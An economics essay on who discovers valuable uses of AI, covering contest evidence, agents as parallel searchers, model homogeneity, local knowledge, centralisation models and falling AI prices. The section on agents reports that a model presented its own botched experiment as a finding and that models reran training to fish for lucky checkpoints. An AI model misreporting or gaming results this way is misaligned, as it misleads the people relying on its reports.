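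The data came from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. In its regular algorithm contests, entrants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and everyone in the same division received the same problems. An automatic test suite scored each solution for correctness, with more points for speed. Entrants worked in virtual rooms of at most 20 people, mostly between 15 and 20. Room sizes varied largely because the company could not fill every room exactly and some people who signed up never appeared. Those people dropped out before seeing the problem or their rivals, so the differences in size were close to accidental. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem and adjusted for the contestants' past ratings, with 9,661 observations on 645 problems from 2001 to 2007.

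The study measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields it drew on, such as geometry or graph theory. One single-field problem asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82 per cent of the 264 submissions were correct. A harder problem, about scoring in three-a-side basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 produced a working solution. One participant recalled that almost everybody had solved it differently.

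| Effect of one more competitor, in points | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Problems in a single field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Problems in several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding competitors lowered the average score on every type of problem, and on routine problems it lowered the top score too. On problems that spanned several fields, the top score rose because the benefit of more attempts outweighed the loss of effort. This gain was small, as five more competitors would add about 11 points, compared with an average top score of 314 across all problems.

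The TopCoder experiment supports parallel search when nobody knows the right approach, and the history of general technologies suggests that people looking for uses of them are often in that position. But TopCoder gave its contestants a defined problem and scored their entries automatically. A firm looking for a use of AI has neither advantage, and may need months of doing business to learn whether an idea worked. Rivals could also discourage firms less than they discouraged contestants, because firms in different trades are not competing for one prize, though the effect could be stronger where dozens of start-ups enter the same trade.

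Variety among the searchers seems to help too. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) of InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems for outsiders. Solvers were more likely to succeed when their expertise was further from the problem's field.

A central company can buy this kind of search when it knows what it is looking for. In 2000 the Canadian mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 in a contest to find new gold targets in a poorly performing mine. More than 1,400 people took part and found 44 productive targets. A model developer can likewise hold a contest for the best way to read a plumber's message. But if it asks for uses nobody has thought of, its own staff must judge the entries, and they may reject the odd ones for the same reasons they didn't think of those uses themselves.

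### Thousands of AI agents inside one company

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, may soon give a developer another way to search in parallel. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that planned computing capacity could support more agents than the United States has workers. If agents can invent and test applications, a developer could have as many searchers as it wants without giving up control.

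The objection could succeed even if the agents think rather alike, provided that their average idea is as good as a firm's and the company can tell which of the million ideas is best. The best of a million independent tries would score about 4.86. If the agents' results have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 3.44, which is still slightly more than 1,000 independent firms would achieve. At a correlation of 0.8 it falls to 2.17, which is less than 100 independent firms would achieve.

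Recent tests give reason to doubt both conditions for now. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

Failing to meet that standard would not rule out agents as searchers, since parallel search can tolerate any number of failures if somebody recognises the successes. Reusing ideas and misjudging results are more serious problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of misjudgement from the October round of the same tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which tied for the best score by meeting 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average, ran a pilot experiment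 on other models but allowed them too few tokens, the units of text that models process, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the other models could do. An agent that made the same mistake when testing a new product could report a faulty test as a discovery.

Another Epoch AI experiment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), came closer to a real search for something new. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to refine a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15 per cent of that method's gains, after the evaluators allowed for its slower training and excluded improvements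 that came from luck, and it seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models got their lucky scores by repeating almost identical training runs, whose scores differ slightly by chance, and keeping the best ones. Fable 5's working notes described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. This is parallel search without variety, and it can find only measurement error. Any large search carries the same risk. If chance accounts for half of the variance in test results, the tool that looks best out of 1,000 will have a true score of about 2.29 on average, instead of the 3.24 it would have if chance played no part. Human firms can make the same mistake, although customers who stop paying will eventually correct them.

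This evidence may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse, and Epoch AI has already handed part of one task, making basic charts, to Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's testers also found that models do better when a task is clearly defined, so agents should be most useful as searchers where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check whether code runs faster, but not whether clerks at a wholesaler will trust a new ordering tool.

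### How alike are the ideas of AI models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, measured how much AI models' responses vary when a question has no single right answer. It covered more than 70 models and used 100 open-ended requests for its main comparison. The researchers turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how close the lists were. Responses from different models were on average between 71 and 82 per cent similar. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the researchers saw two main clusters, in which time was a river or a weaver.

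Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and disputed much of this interpretation. Of their 750 responses, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river, but the rest used many different images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Their more important criticism was that two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will measure as similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still had a similarity above 0.8, the level the earlier study had treated as convergence. Pairs in the earlier study passed this level two or three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the published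 evidence does not settle whether models are unusually alike, partly because nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made such a comparison, using 23 models and 13 languages. In every language, the models' responses were more similar to each other than people's were. The average similarity was 0.857 between responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models. Responses from different models were also more similar than responses from different people, though the human sample was small, with about three writers for each request.

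These numbers measure how similar two texts are, so they cannot be used as ρ in the formula above, which measures how closely the value of one idea tracks the value of another. Two proposals for an ordering tool may use nearly the same words but differ in the one detail that decides whether clerks will use it. Still, the gap between 0.857 and 0.750 suggests that a developer relying on copies of its own model gives up some variety that a mixture of models would provide. The developer can recover some of that variety with little effort. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the responses more diverse, and a developer could also give its agents different data or have them use competitors' models.

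### Firms that ask the same model

Application firms face the same problem if they rely on a model to decide what to build. A thousand businesses that ask one popular model for product ideas may receive much the same list. Their customers, staff and records still differ, but those differences help only if they influence which ideas the firms try.

Relying on a model could still be worthwhile, since it may improve the average idea. Suppose that AI advice makes every firm's ideas half a standard deviation better but raises the correlation between firms from 0.3 to 0.6. With ten firms, the loss of variety lowers the expected best idea by 0.31 standard deviations, so the advice still helps overall. With 1,000 firms, the loss is 0.66, which is more than the advice adds. Each firm would still be right to take the advice, because its own ideas improve and almost all the harm from lost variety falls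 on others.

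## Local knowledge and whether AI moves it to the centre

Firms that ask the same model for advice still know different things about their own customers, staff and stock. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his best-known case against central planning on this kind of knowledge. Socialist economists believed that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could ever have that information.

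Hayek saw the dispute as one over who should do the planning, since everyone in an economy makes plans. A central authority could collect what many people know, or those people could be given the extra information they need to fit their plans together. He granted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that business also depends on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper may earn a living by filling half-empty steamers, and an estate agent by knowing about temporary opportunities.

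Much of this knowledge disappears when officials turn it into statistics, because they have to lump together things that differ in quality or location, and a decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek thought central planning would be far easier if circumstances stayed the same, but even a highly mechanised factory keeps running only because people make new arrangements every day. He concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

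That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices provide that information. If a source of tin runs out, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin without having to know why. Prices are less helpful to someone looking for a new use of AI, since an ordering tool that nobody has built has no price. A software company that might build one has to learn about the wholesaler's business in some other way.

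### Information that is costly to move

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, the MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel (1994) studied what this kind of learning costs. He defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form a particular person can use. Some information is sticky because it is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it. For example, swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and most don't know they do this. In other cases the recipient lacks the background to understand the information, or its owner charges for it. Von Hippel cites David Teece's study of 26 international technology transfers, in which sending and absorbing the know-how took 19 per cent of project costs on average and up to 59 per cent.

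Information can also be sticky because nobody knows which part of it matters. Von Hippel and a colleague, Marcie Tyre, followed 27 breakdowns of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers' laboratory was two or three hours' drive from the factory, and the work moved between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. Each fact the engineers needed was easy to send, but they could identify the right facts only by running tests in the factory. The alternative was to send the laboratory a description of practically everything there. AI could make the right facts much easier to find, because a model can search through records that no engineer would have time to read, but somebody still has to make the records.

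Von Hippel argues that when information is sticky, or hard to transfer, problem-solving tends to move to where the information is. If both manufacturer and customer hold sticky information, someone may pay to make one side's knowledge easier to transfer. Makers of custom computer chips used to design each chip from the customer's description, build a prototype, send it off for testing and start again. Later they built their knowledge of their factories into design software, which customers used to design and test chips themselves. It made more sense to invest in transferring the chip makers' knowledge because every customer needed it, whereas each customer's knowledge of its own product was useful only once.

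A general AI model resembles the chip makers' software because its developer packages abilities that everyone needs and leaves customers to adapt them. But the same reasoning can favour moving local knowledge to the centre. If a thousand wholesalers use the same nicknames for valves, somebody can profit by collecting the nicknames once and selling them to everyone. The knowledge most likely to stay local is the kind few other firms would pay for, such as which of a wholesaler's customers always orders the wrong size.

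### How often users innovate first

In an earlier book, *The Sources of Innovation* (1988), von Hippel traced who first developed hundreds of innovations to the point of producing useful results. The table shows six of the nine fields he studied. The percentages exclude innovations for which he lacked the information.

| Field | Innovations studied | By users | By manufacturers | By suppliers or others |
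|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pultrusion (a way of making fibre-reinforced plastic) | 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Scientific instruments | 111 | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| Making semiconductors and circuit boards | 49 | 67% | 21% | 12% |
| Equipment for connecting wires | 20 | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Plastics additives | 16 | 8% | 92% | 0% |
| Tractor shovels | 16 | 6% | 94% | 0% |

Several of the samples are small, but the differences are too large to dismiss. The differences are also evidence against a simple version of the local-knowledge argument. Builders who used tractor shovels presumably knew their work as well as scientists knew theirs, yet the manufacturers developed nearly all the innovations. Von Hippel's explanation is that innovations come from whoever expects to profit most from them. A factory that improves its own machinery can often keep the improvement secret, whereas a machine maker has to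 show it to buyers.

Most users may not innovate, even in fields where some do. Von Hippel and Glen Urban studied software for laying out circuit boards and identified a group they called lead users, who ran into new needs before the rest of the market and had a lot to gain from meeting those needs. Among lead users, 87 per cent had built their own system, compared with 1 per cent of other users. Product concepts based on the lead users' work also appealed to the other users.

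Manufacturers sometimes know about a need and leave it unmet. In a later survey of 102 Australian libraries by von Hippel and two colleagues, 26 per cent had modified their computerised catalogues beyond the adjustments the makers provided. Managers at two of the manufacturers judged that about 70 per cent of these modifications had at least medium commercial importance. Yet the companies learned something new from only 10 to 20 per cent of the modifications. For most of the rest, they already knew what libraries wanted but had not yet built it. If this pattern is common, a model developer could know everything its customers know and still leave many uses to them.

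People also innovate at home. Sichel and von Hippel (2021) estimated that in 2017 American households invested about half as much in creating products for themselves as businesses spent developing new products for consumers. The estimate measures how much effort people put in and is little evidence of how useful the results were to anyone else.

### How large organisations left the mainframe

Some local knowledge does not exist until users have worked with a technology for a while. Bresnahan and Greenstein studied a case in which many large organisations had to create such knowledge at the same time. In the late 1980s, they ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, which were powerful but hard to use. The alternative was client/server computing, in which easy-to-use personal computers request data from shared servers. Technologists expected a fairly quick change because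 they thought designers would only have to combine the best features of existing products.

Mainframe sellers soon lost sales and market value, but their customers took much longer to switch. Total mainframe capacity in corporate data centres at first kept growing, though more slowly. Bresnahan and Greenstein compared explanations for the delay using surveys that covered more than half of the large-scale computing users in the United States. The evidence pointed to the cost of co-invention. It did not support the popular explanations that vendors had locked customers in, that computer departments were obstructing change, or that users had misjudged the technology. Organisations with complex or unusual applications found the switch hardest, and commercial software did little to help. There were tens of thousands of large systems, no two exactly alike, and each had its own business's routines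 built into it.

Users had spent years inventing the systems that were so hard to replace. Banks used computers to automate and control large clerical tasks, and later created networks of cash machines and call centres that could settle account problems over the phone. Bresnahan and Greenstein note that users tend to invent such high-value applications only after considerable experience with simpler ones. A computer maker that had copied everything bankers knew at the start would have lacked what they learned later.

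### Who should own what when knowledge can move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local knowledge into something a central office can use. AI can read old paper records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that no person would notice. The chapter is about transformative AI, meaning systems that could do all the cognitive work people do. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig analyse the effects of such systems using a standard economic theory in which the ownership of assets affects how hard people work.

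In a hypothetical café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, either the headquarters or the managers could own the shops. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation or specify a reward for every useful kind of effort, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The three parties first settle who owns what, then each decides how much effort to make, and finally they divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her shop can threaten to leave and run it alone, so she keeps more of what her effort produces and has more reason to make that effort.

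The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each of the three parties the average of what they add across every possible order of joining the business. The managers can work together only through the headquarters. In half of the orders, a manager joins before the headquarters and adds only what she could achieve alone. In a sixth, she joins after the headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last, and her effort is worth the same whoever owns the shops, so these orders don't affect the comparison.

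Two numbers decide the outcome:

- α (alpha) measures local autonomy. It is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could achieve without the headquarters.
- λ (lambda) measures the gain from coordination. It is the factor by which her effort becomes more valuable when the headquarters directs both shops together. (Bresnahan's λ, the share of value an inventor keeps, is unrelated.)

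Suppose that some extra effort by one manager adds $60 when she works with the headquarters and uses only her own shop. If α is 0.2, she could produce $12 of that alone. Her reward for the effort is then:

| Owner of the shops | Knowledge stays with the managers | AI makes the knowledge transferable |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 60 × 1/6 = $10 | 60 × λ × 1/6 = $10λ |
| Managers | 60 × 1/6 + 12 × 1/2 = $16 | $16 |

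As long as only the managers know how to run their shops, headquarters gains nothing from owning both shops when one manager is missing, because it doesn't know how to run that manager's shop. Its incentives are the same whether or not it owns the shops. The managers have stronger incentives when they own the shops, so local ownership creates more value, as Hayek would have expected.

Once the headquarters can hold the knowledge for both shops, it can coordinate them. Central ownership now gives the managers a stronger incentive if 10λ > 16, which means λ > 1.6. The general condition is λ > 1 + 3α. If the managers could achieve half as much alone (α = 0.5), coordination would have to make their effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Central ownership also gives the headquarters more reason to invest, so when the condition holds, everyone has a stronger incentive and total value rises.

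The condition is sufficient for centralisation to be better, but not necessary. If λ were 1.4 and α were 0.2, the managers would have less incentive to invest under central ownership, but the headquarters would have more, and its extra investment might outweigh the drop in theirs. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any industry.

### How much one headquarters can handle

Knowledge that can travel is of little use to a headquarters with no time to deal with it. In a second version of the model there are N similar managers, and the headquarters can process information about only K of their shops. Central ownership is then better if

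λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α = 0.2, the threshold is about 6.22 if the headquarters can handle two shops, 2.49 if it can handle five, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. AI raises this capacity, K, by letting one office take in more information before each decision. The formula probably makes partial control look worse than it is, because in it a manager gains nothing from working with a headquarters that has no time for her shop, whereas a real chain could leave such a shop largely to its manager.

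In both versions of the model, people put more or less effort into a business whose possibilities are already known, and nobody looks for a use that no one has thought of. The model is therefore better suited to studying who should run an established business than who will discover the next one.

### Cookies and supermarkets

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's historical evidence comes mainly from retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops with a computer system controlled from headquarters. The system used forecasts of customer traffic to determine when to mix dough, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level."

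Walmart did something similar on a far larger scale. From 1987, a private satellite network gave its headquarters up-to-the-minute sales figures for individual products in every store. By 1991, another system was generating each store's replenishment orders, and managers at headquarters decided exactly what each store would stock.

Retailing as a whole became more concentrated. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. The four largest companies' share rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger.

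The two company histories are better evidence than the market shares, because a large chain can leave many decisions to its shops, and chains may grow through mergers or cheaper purchasing. But baking cookies and restocking shelves are repetitive jobs with easily measured results, so the histories are weak evidence about how firms find new uses for a technology. The companies that gained control were also users of computers. They found these uses in their own businesses, and their computer suppliers did not end up running the shops. In the ecosystem argument's terms, Mrs. Fields and Walmart were both application firms, even though their headquarters took power from their branches.

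### Where decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several exceptions. Machine-learning systems can fail in rare situations with little data, and when people's tastes are highly individual. Distance can also matter. A radio signal takes several minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own. The law may also keep decisions decentralised. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent companies from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a pilot or a doctor to stay in charge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to get better at rare cases, which would reduce exceptions of that kind.

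Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that local decision-making may do better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. This is a large concession on the question of who finds new uses, because people usually look for them under those conditions. Their theory is consistent with scattered firms discovering a use and a central office taking it over once it has become routine.

A central office that takes over may also stop people from learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which good decisions require both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. People who work something out for themselves gain some of both, and a little of the general knowledge reaches everyone else. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example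 of a programmer who fixes a rare fault and posts the solution on a public forum. If an AI agent supplies the right answer for each person's situation, people make less effort to learn and add less to shared knowledge.

In the model, sufficiently accurate AI advice can eventually destroy general knowledge if people respond by learning much less themselves. The personalised advice then becomes useless too, because nobody has the general knowledge needed to apply it. Mandatory training would make this collapse less likely. So would AI that produced new knowledge itself, though that effect would have to be very strong to prevent any erosion. These results are theoretical, and the harm does not depend on who owns the AI, so a thousand independent firms could cause it as easily as one developer. But they show a problem with treating local knowledge as an asset that AI can copy once, because people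 may stop renewing it. For example, if a wholesaler's clerks no longer work out what difficult orders mean, they may not learn to interpret next year's.

### Goldfarb's reply

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* in response to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter. He agrees that AI could centralise power in organisations but thinks it could also decentralise it. In a franchise, the headquarters has much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while many local routines are already in the franchise manual. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, the headquarters, rather than the local owner, may lose its advantage. A restaurant owner could then forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

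AI may also let one person do work that used to take a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams without it. Coordination also doesn't always require common ownership. Shopify, which provides software for online shops, gives small sellers tools for payments, deliveries and sales analysis, but leaves the business decisions to them.

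Goldfarb's argument can be expressed in the café model, where an owner who can do more alone has a higher α. If AI raised α from 0.2 to 0.6, the coordination gain needed to meet the condition for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recognise that the headquarters' knowledge can move outward and make local ownership feasible where it was not before, but they expect centralisation to remain more attractive where businesses depend heavily on one another. The two sides disagree largely about whether AI will raise the gains from coordination faster than it raises what people can do without a headquarters, which neither has measured.

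Goldfarb's case also depends on wide access to AI. He expects competition among developers to limit their power, and thinks regulation that allows open models would limit it further. If one company had the only good model, a restaurant owner who left the franchise might become dependent on that company instead.

Goldfarb does not assume that decentralisation would be good for society. Personalised content could divide people further, as he thinks the internet has already done. Widely available AI could also make it easier to carry out cyberattacks, spread misinformation or develop advanced weapons. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry about centralisation, because companies that concentrate economic power may also gain influence over governments and public debate. Both sets of dangers could affect how much freedom governments give people to look for valuable uses of AI, though they have little to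 do with who finds the most valuable ones.

### Is a model developer a headquarters?

The headquarters in the café model can own the shops, whereas an AI developer does not own its customers' warehouses. In the plumbing trade, the closest match to the café model would be a national chain that bought independent wholesalers and used AI to run their branches. Those purchases would leave fewer firms to look for new uses of AI, but the developer would still be only a supplier.

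The gains from coordination would also differ. Two branches of one chain can share stock and deliveries, but a plumbing wholesaler and a dental practice have almost nothing to coordinate, even if both use the same model. A developer may still benefit from serving both, because what it learns from one could improve the product it sells to the other. That gain comes from pooling knowledge, whereas λ measures the gain from managing assets together.

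The developer would also have far more managers to deal with than a café chain has. As the number of managers grows, the threshold approaches (1 + α) divided by the share of managers the headquarters can handle. If a developer could closely direct the businesses of a tenth of its customers and α were 0.2, coordination would have to make their effort 12 times as valuable. The model also has only one headquarters, while a wholesaler can switch to another developer or use an open-weight model. These options give the wholesaler a better fallback, much as a higher α would.

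The analogy is stronger if a customer hands over decisions as well as data. A developer whose agents set a wholesaler's prices and ordered its stock would control much of the business without owning its building. If the developer did the same for many wholesalers, it could coordinate them, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument would apply fairly directly.

### What developers may learn from customers' data

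A developer could also obtain a wholesaler's knowledge without running any part of its business, by training models on the wholesaler's orders and its clerks' corrections. Contracts can prevent this. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, dated 17 June 2025, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", according to a copy captured in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Business customers keep the rights to their inputs and own the outputs.

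Customers of other developers may have less protection. Terms.Law, a commentator's comparison of the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rates Anthropic's default rules on training as the most protective of users.

With consumer accounts, by contrast, Anthropic trains on chats unless the user opts out, according to Terms.Law's reading of its policy. Even after a user opts out, the company trains on material that the user sends feedback about or that is flagged for safety review, according to consumer terms quoted by ConductAtlas. A clerk who pastes a difficult order into a personal account may therefore give away knowledge that the employer's contract would have protected.

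A developer that promises not to train on customers' content can still learn from them in other ways. It knows how much each customer buys and what they ask for. Engineers it sends to work with a customer will remember what they saw, though confidentiality clauses may limit how they use it. A customer can also agree to share its data in return for a lower price or a better product. If the knowledge is worth more at the centre, developers should be willing to pay for it. In Nadella's learning loop, a firm keeps its own tests and records, so it would at least have something to sell.

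Contracts restrict customers too. Anthropic's terms for schools forbid using the service to build a competing product or reverse engineering it, and an earlier version of its commercial terms had the same ban. A customer can use the model in its own trade, as Goldfarb expects, but cannot freely use it to replace the developer. The more applications a developer sells, the more of its customers' products could count as competing.

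## How cheap and reliable AI supply affects experimentation

Even a firm that knows its trade well has to pay to find out whether an idea for using AI works. A trial is worth running when its chance of success multiplied by its payoff exceeds its cost. For a payoff of $1 million, the chance of success must be above 10 per cent if the trial costs $100,000, but only above 0.1 per cent if it costs $1,000.

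Few committees would approve an idea that probably has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and discussing it could easily take more than $1,000 of the members' time. Nobody can estimate such small chances in advance. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that it can be virtually impossible to know whether a product will succeed before investing in it. When a trial costs less than discussing it, it is often sensible to let whoever had the idea try it. Two hundred $1,000 trials, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of returning $1 million, would cost $200,000 and return $1 million on average, although there is a 37 per cent chance that all would fail.

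Cheap trials can also make expensive projects worthwhile. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of earning $1 million. A firm that goes ahead without testing the idea loses $50,000 on average. It could instead run a small test and continue only if the idea passes. In the table below, every good idea passes the test, but some bad ones do too.

| First test | Bad ideas that pass | Expected return |
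|---|---|---|
| None | All | −$50,000 |
| Costs $50,000 | 10% | −$14,500 |
| Costs $1,000 | 10% | $34,500 |
| Costs $1,000 | 80% | −$32,000 |

The project becomes worth starting when the test is both cheap and informative, because a cheap test that most bad ideas pass saves the firm very little.

### Venture investment after cloud computing

In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power by the hour, so a new software company no longer had to buy servers before it had customers. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studied how investors responded as technology made it cheaper to start a company. Many adopted "spray and pray", giving a larger number of start-ups a little money and limited supervision, and were more likely to abandon them later. An early draft, *Entrepreneurship and the Cost of Experimentation* (2013), developed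 a theoretical model of this behaviour and tested it on data about American start-ups. It found that investors were backing younger and less proven founders, and that the pattern was strongest in the parts of industry where technology had cut the cost of starting a business.

This is what the calculation above predicts, since investors can accept a lower chance of success when each attempt costs less. A general boom in venture capital is a weaker explanation, because it should have affected the other parts of industry about as much. Changes in demand are harder to rule out with this comparison, because smartphones and social networks were spreading in the same years and created opportunities mainly for the kinds of company that rented computing power.

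Ewens and colleagues found that the cheaper experiments led to a disproportionate rise in innovations whose prospects investors could learn about quickly and cheaply. Complex technologies, where early experiments cost more and reveal less, lost some of their share.

If the most valuable uses of AI are also the hardest to invent, as Bresnahan and Greenstein found for computers, cheap models will lead firms to run many more trials, but the number of trials of the most valuable uses will grow much less. A plumbing wholesaler can find out within a week whether a model recognises valves in photographs, but it might have to reorganise a warehouse and wait a year to find out whether AI would let it run the business with half the stock.

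### How fast AI prices have fallen

In 2025 Epoch AI took the scores that leading models had achieved on six benchmarks over three years and calculated how quickly the price of matching each score fell. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, so a job costing $1,000 would cost $25 a year later. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less confident that they would last.

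Other estimates vary just as much with the task. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *The Price of Progress*, using a larger set of prices, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling rapidly. They cite research showing that the cost of a correct answer to mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and only 3.23-fold on another.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years within the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years within the middle tier. Even at the faster rate, prices would fall only about 44-fold in six years. The 600-fold fall therefore probably reflects buyers' ability to move to cheaper kinds of model as well as price cuts within each kind.

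AI prices can rise as well as fall. In June 2026 the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported, in *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), that prices had risen earlier in the year before a wave of cuts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 per cent in late May, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80 per cent on 30 July. Without that cut, Luna would have been poor value compared with V4-Pro, according to Woolf (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*.

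OpenAI left the price of its most powerful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged and raised the price of a faster version, according to 凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026) ("US-China competition in large AI models intensifies"). GPT-5.6 Sol had launched in June at the same price as its predecessor. A firm whose idea needs the newest abilities may therefore see no price drop until a cheaper model catches up. Developers can also ration a model by limiting its use without changing its price. For a week in July, Anthropic let many subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on its new Fable 5 model, and after that they had to pay for it with separate credits.

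### How much of a trial's cost is the model

To see roughly what these prices mean for an experiment, suppose the software company tests the wholesaler's ordering tool on a month of orders. There are 12,000 orders, and each takes 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens. For the last column, suppose instead that an agent handles each order, checking stock, looking up past purchases and reviewing its own work, and uses 50 times as many tokens.

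| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Reading each order once | Using an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | $1 / $6 | $46 | $2,280 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 / $1.20 | $9 | $456 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model, after a 20% cut | $2 / $12 | $91 | $4,560 |
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot | $3 / $15 | $126 | $6,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $228 | $11,400 |

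Staff also have to check the results, which costs $5,000 at one minute per order and $25 an hour. Luna's 80 per cent price cut therefore lowers the total cost of the simple trial by less than 1 per cent, but lowers that of the agent trial by about a quarter. Staff time and changes to the business already account for almost the whole cost of a simple tool, so further price cuts will do little to encourage experiments with such tools. Prices still matter a great deal for agents and other uses that consume many tokens.

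The number of tokens needed for a fixed task has been falling too. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI data, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini on a high reasoning setting used 43 million output tokens to solve about 27 per cent of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting got the same score with 5 million.

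But firms give new models new tasks, which can take more tokens. A fivefold increase in tokens cancels an 80 per cent price cut, and the agent in the example uses 50 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models. This helps explain how companies that use AI heavily could complain for months about soaring token costs, as 凤凰网 reported, while the price of any given ability was falling. Their bills may have risen because each task took more tokens or because they were attempting more tasks. Attempting more tasks would be good news for the search for new uses, but we can't tell from complaints about the total bill which of the two happened.

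### Cheaper and open-weight models

In June 2026, the Chinese business publication Caixin reported in *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* that large companies and start-ups unhappy with rising costs were increasingly using cheaper models, some of them Chinese. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post from a weekly price index, reported that open models cost 81 per cent less than closed ones on equivalent platforms. The models may also differ in quality.

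A firm can use frontier and open-weight models in turn. Unilever's trade claims system, for example, began with a frontier model and moved to open-weight models once the team had a benchmark for the task. Most of the savings come after the firm has found the use, when it runs the system every day. The firm still explores on the expensive model, but lower running costs make more ideas worth exploring because a use has to earn more than it costs to run.

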